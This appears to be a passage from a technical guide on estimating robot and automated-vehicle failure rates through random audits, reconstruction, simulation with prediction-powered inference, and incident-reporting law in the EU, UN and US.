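For a random audit, the operators draw runs from the log, pick a random point on each route, and send a technician there with a friction meter. Drawing from the log gives busy aisles more weight than ones the robot seldom enters. The points are random because a technician who chose them might avoid the loading door on a rainy day. The meter should use the same rubber as the robot's wheels, because friction depends on both surfaces, and the technician should arrive before any spill dries.

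A test site has instruments fixed in one place. For example, cameras above 20 m of one aisle could measure every stop a robot makes there. They would reveal worn tyres or a failing slip sensor, because those faults move with the robot, but not a new floor polish three aisles away.

The number of measured runs needed depends on how low a failure rate the operators want to demonstrate. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, about 3/n. To show that the robot overshoots in fewer than 0.02% of runs, the operators need about 15,000 runs with a measured outcome and no overshoot. A single overshoot raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to almost 24,000 runs.

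About 150 random friction measurements are enough to show that under 2% of floors are slippery, provided none of them finds a slippery floor. At ten minutes each, they take 25 hours. Any floor with friction below 0.34 has to count as slippery, since the robot needs at least that much to stop within 1 m from 2.0 m/s.

The smaller audit supports the claim about overshoots only with the help of this equation:

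overshoot rate = share of runs with an emergency stop × share of those stops that overshoot

If 1% of runs include an emergency stop and 2% of those stops overshoot, overshoots occur in 0.02% of runs. But the technician measured floors rather than emergency stops, so the operators have to assume that emergency stops are no more common on slippery floors than elsewhere, and that the robot always stops in time on other floors. Suppose the slippery floors are near the loading door, where people often cross, and 5% of runs there include an emergency stop. Overshoots then occur in 2% × 5% = 0.1% of runs, five times the claimed rate. The second assumption would fail if the brakes were worn, which a friction meter cannot detect.

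The operators could instead stage 150 emergency stops at random points, with a soft dummy as the obstacle, and measure each one with a tape measure. This would test the brakes and the floor together. They would still have to assume that real emergencies happen in the same mix of places as the staged stops.

A site has to be well below the limit to be likely to pass. If 1% of floors are slippery, 150 measurements will include at least one slippery floor 78% of the time, and the audit will then fail to show that the share is under 2%. A plan that allows one slippery floor needs about 240 measurements. The operators have to choose the plan in advance, because measuring until the result looks good invalidates the 95% figure. They also have to spread the measurements out, because if whole aisles tend to be wet or dry, thirty readings in each of five aisles provide less information than 150 independent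 readings.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some outcomes become known without a special measurement, like the surgical patient's condition three weeks after the operation. A customer opens a box and finds the contents crushed, or a weekly inspection reveals a dented shelf. These are real outcomes that take little effort to collect. But an overshoot in an empty aisle damages nothing, so it never enters the records.

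Delay also distorts comparisons between software versions. If half of all damage complaints take more than two weeks to arrive, runs from two weeks ago will have only half of their eventual complaints, and the latest version will look better than the one before it. The operators should compare versions after the same waiting time, and store the version number with every run so that a late complaint counts against the right version.

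### Reconstructing and replaying a run

A moving robot has to act on what it has observed so far, but a program that analyses the recording afterwards can also use later observations. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) applies this idea to driving. Its program detects objects in each LiDAR scan, links detections of the same object across the recording, and combines the views. One scan may capture only a car's rear bumper while another, a few seconds later, captures its whole side, so combining them gives a better estimate of the car's size and position. The resulting labels were considerably more accurate than those of two detectors designed to run on the vehicle.

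The same approach can recover the warehouse robot's stopping distance. Wheel sensors fail when the wheels lock, but LiDAR scans from before and after the stop show how far the robot moved relative to the shelves. The stopping formula then gives the friction:

μ = v² / (2 × 9.81 × (d − 0.2v))

If the robot takes 2.44 m to stop from 2.0 m/s, the friction coefficient is 0.10. A gentler stop gives only a lower limit. For example, if the robot slows at 3.4 m/s² without slipping, the coefficient is at least 0.35, which is enough for an emergency stop from full speed. Braking this hard at every ordinary stop would provide regular, useful measurements, but a badly stacked load might fall. Steady driving provides no information about friction, even with the whole recording.

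Reconstructed labels are estimates. If a smear on the lens hid a person throughout the run, the person will be missing from the reconstruction too. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* also compares its labels with labels made by people, but people who work from the same recordings can miss the same things. The operators should therefore measure a random sample of stops with a tape and compare the measurements with the reconstructed labels.

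Developers can also replay a logged event in a simulator. They rebuild the aisle, give the simulated robot its logged position and speed, and test what would have happened if the person had been half a metre closer or the robot had used a newer policy. They have to supply the friction themselves. If no hard stop revealed it, they should replay the event over the whole plausible range of friction and report every outcome.

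A replay with the original policy should first reproduce what happened. If the real robot took 0.9 m to stop and the simulated one takes 0.6 m, something in the simulation is wrong. A replay that matches can still be unrealistic under a new policy, because a recorded person follows the same path even when the simulated robot brakes earlier than the real one did.

### Combining many automatic judgments with a few true labels

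Video judges and simulators can assess thousands of runs, but their errors bias the average. Prediction-powered inference measures that bias on a small random sample and subtracts it. With N automatically judged runs and n further runs that also have a true label, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) × Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) is the automatic judgment of a run and y is the true outcome. The first term is the average judgment. The second, called the rectifier, is the average amount by which the judgments were too low.

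Suppose a video judge marks 3% of 10,000 runs as failures. The operators measure the true outcomes of 200 more runs, chosen at random, with these results:

| Judge's verdict | Truly failed | Truly succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 5 | 1 |
| Success | 5 | 189 |

The judge reported 6 failures in the sample, but there were 10. The rectifier is (10 − 6)/200 = 2 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 3% + 2% = 5%.

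The 200 true labels alone also give an estimate of 5%, but adding the judge makes it more precise. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 1.5 percentage points for the labels alone and 1.2 for the combination. Reaching 1.2 with labels alone would take about 315 audited runs. If the judge had instead marked 3% of runs at random, the combined estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to 2.0 points, so the operators would do better to ignore the judge.

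The method helps much less with rare failures. If the judge and the labels agree on all 200 runs, the rectifier is zero, but by the 3/n rule the judge could be missing failures in up to 1.5% of runs. Showing that it misses failures in fewer than 0.02% of runs would again take about 15,000 audited runs.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply the method to robots, using a simulated copy of each trial as the automatic judgment. They tested a robot arm on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

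For that policy, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. The simulator reduced the number of hardware trials needed to reach that width by more than 25%. For a second policy, a version of the vision-language-action model π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

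Leaving out one of π0's four starting positions eliminated the saving. That position was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation, which accounted for much of the agreement between the two. Among the other three positions, the correlation was −0.05 and the simulator did not help. Developers should check the correlation on a few paired trials before running thousands of simulated ones. Extra simulation also helps only up to a point, because it cannot reduce the uncertainty in the rectifier, which depends on the number of real trials.

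The confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials if the real and simulated cases come from the same population and the developers choose at random which ones to test in reality. The experiment met the first condition only approximately, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Badithela and colleagues instead took the extra simulated objects from another library and removed those unlike the real ones. They also tested control variates, another method of combining real and simulated trials. As simulations were added, its intervals could contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

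Other groups have since taken up the approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same estimator for delicate manipulation tasks and builds the simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns photographs into a scene that can be viewed from new angles. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) addresses the related problem of which real trials to run when the limit is 100. Its algorithms choose the camera viewpoint, table height and object position for each trial. Because the algorithms may favour difficult or unusual settings, developers who select trials this way cannot simply average the results and need a statistical model or weights to correct for the selection.

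### What reviews of alarms and accidents leave out

Many operators look closely at a run only after an alarm or an accident. The detector in the earlier example raised 266 alarms in 1,000 runs and caught 38 of the 50 failures. A team that reviews only the runs with alarms will therefore report a failure rate of 3.8% instead of 5%. If a manager then raises the alarm threshold so that the detector catches only 25 failures, the reported rate will fall to 2.5%, even though the robot performs as before.

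Accident reports have a similar bias. Staff will report an overshoot that nearly hits someone, but nobody may notice one in an empty aisle at night. Busy aisles will then look more dangerous relative to quiet ones than they really are.

The operators can correct the estimate by also reviewing a random sample of the runs without an alarm. Suppose they review all 266 alarms and find 38 failures, then review 100 of the other 734 runs. Each sampled run represents 7.34 runs, so if two of them failed, the estimated total is 38 + 2 × 7.34 ≈ 53 failures, or 5.3% of all runs. There is a 17% chance that the sample contains none of the 12 missed failures. Even then, the operators can report that the runs without an alarm probably included no more than about 20 failures, a limit they could not establish by reviewing only the alarms.

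The general rule is to weight each reviewed run by one divided by its probability of selection. This works only if the operators know that probability and it is above zero for every run. Reviewers should not know which runs had an alarm. They also need evidence that can show the failure, since video often does not show whether parts touched.

Prediction-powered inference fails badly without random selection. In this example, the detector marks 26.6% of runs as failures. Only 14.3% of those runs failed, so a rectifier computed from them alone would be 14.3% − 100% = −85.7%, and the estimated failure rate would be 26.6% − 85.7% ≈ −59%. A rectifier computed from a random sample of all runs would average 5% − 26.6% = −21.6%, which gives the correct 5%.

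### What the law requires

Several laws require manufacturers to keep records or report incidents, but the duties differ by product and some do not apply yet. For the warehouse robot, the relevant EU law is the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, monitor performance after sale, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers of high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

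*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* removes machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime and instructs the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, including those on logs, monitoring and incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the general health and safety requirements for machines still apply (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*).

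The amended law also narrows the term "safety component" to AI systems intended by their provider to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems that serve solely for automation or efficiency. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the robot's obstacle monitor is a safety component but the policy that chooses its speed is not. An overseer should check which of the two the required logs will cover.

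For road vehicles, UN News (2026) reported in June that new international rules on automated driving will require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report real-world performance, and to show that their virtual test tools are credible. The main instrument, UN Regulation No. 185, is not in force yet. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, which makes the quality of the monitoring data especially important.

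A parallel UN text covers countries, such as the United States, that use a different approval system. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists reports of "critical and significant occurrences" and an on-board store of safety-relevant data among its requirements. The text does not bind American manufacturers directly. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country has to begin its own process for adopting the text and may decline.

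In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads in which an automated system was engaged within the preceding 30 seconds. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated driving, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle has to be towed, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

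Companies must report alleged crashes, whether or not they have verified them. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) justifies this rule on the grounds that early reports arrive while the evidence is fresh, and says that the agency investigates further where necessary. The agency estimates that it will receive about 9,600 reports a year. Companies do not have to report near misses. They also do not have to report the total distance their vehicles drive, so the reports alone cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA says the programme is an early warning system and not a means of comparing companies.

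The reports themselves still contain errors. NHTSA found that companies had recorded driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, criticised the 2025 order in its statement *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* for doing little about companies that underreport crashes.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Required records | Ground truth they may contain |
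|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and machinery regulation | New duties from December 2027 and by August 2028 | Logs, monitoring data, serious incidents | The harm in a serious incident, once investigated |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | In force from late January 2027 at the earliest | Performance monitoring and reports | Outcomes that the manufacturer has confirmed |
| US General Order | In force | Crash reports | Deaths, tow-aways and air bag deployments, once confirmed |

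Logs kept under any of these rules mainly record what the system sensed and did, including its mistaken estimates, and a stop that overshot without hitting anything probably won't count as a serious incident. If an overseer wants a failure rate, the contract should therefore also require the operator to count all runs and emergency stops, measure the floor at randomly selected places, and record each place's selection probability and the software version in use. The overseer can then redraw the random sample from the log, check that the technician visited those places, and repeat some of the measurements with another meter.
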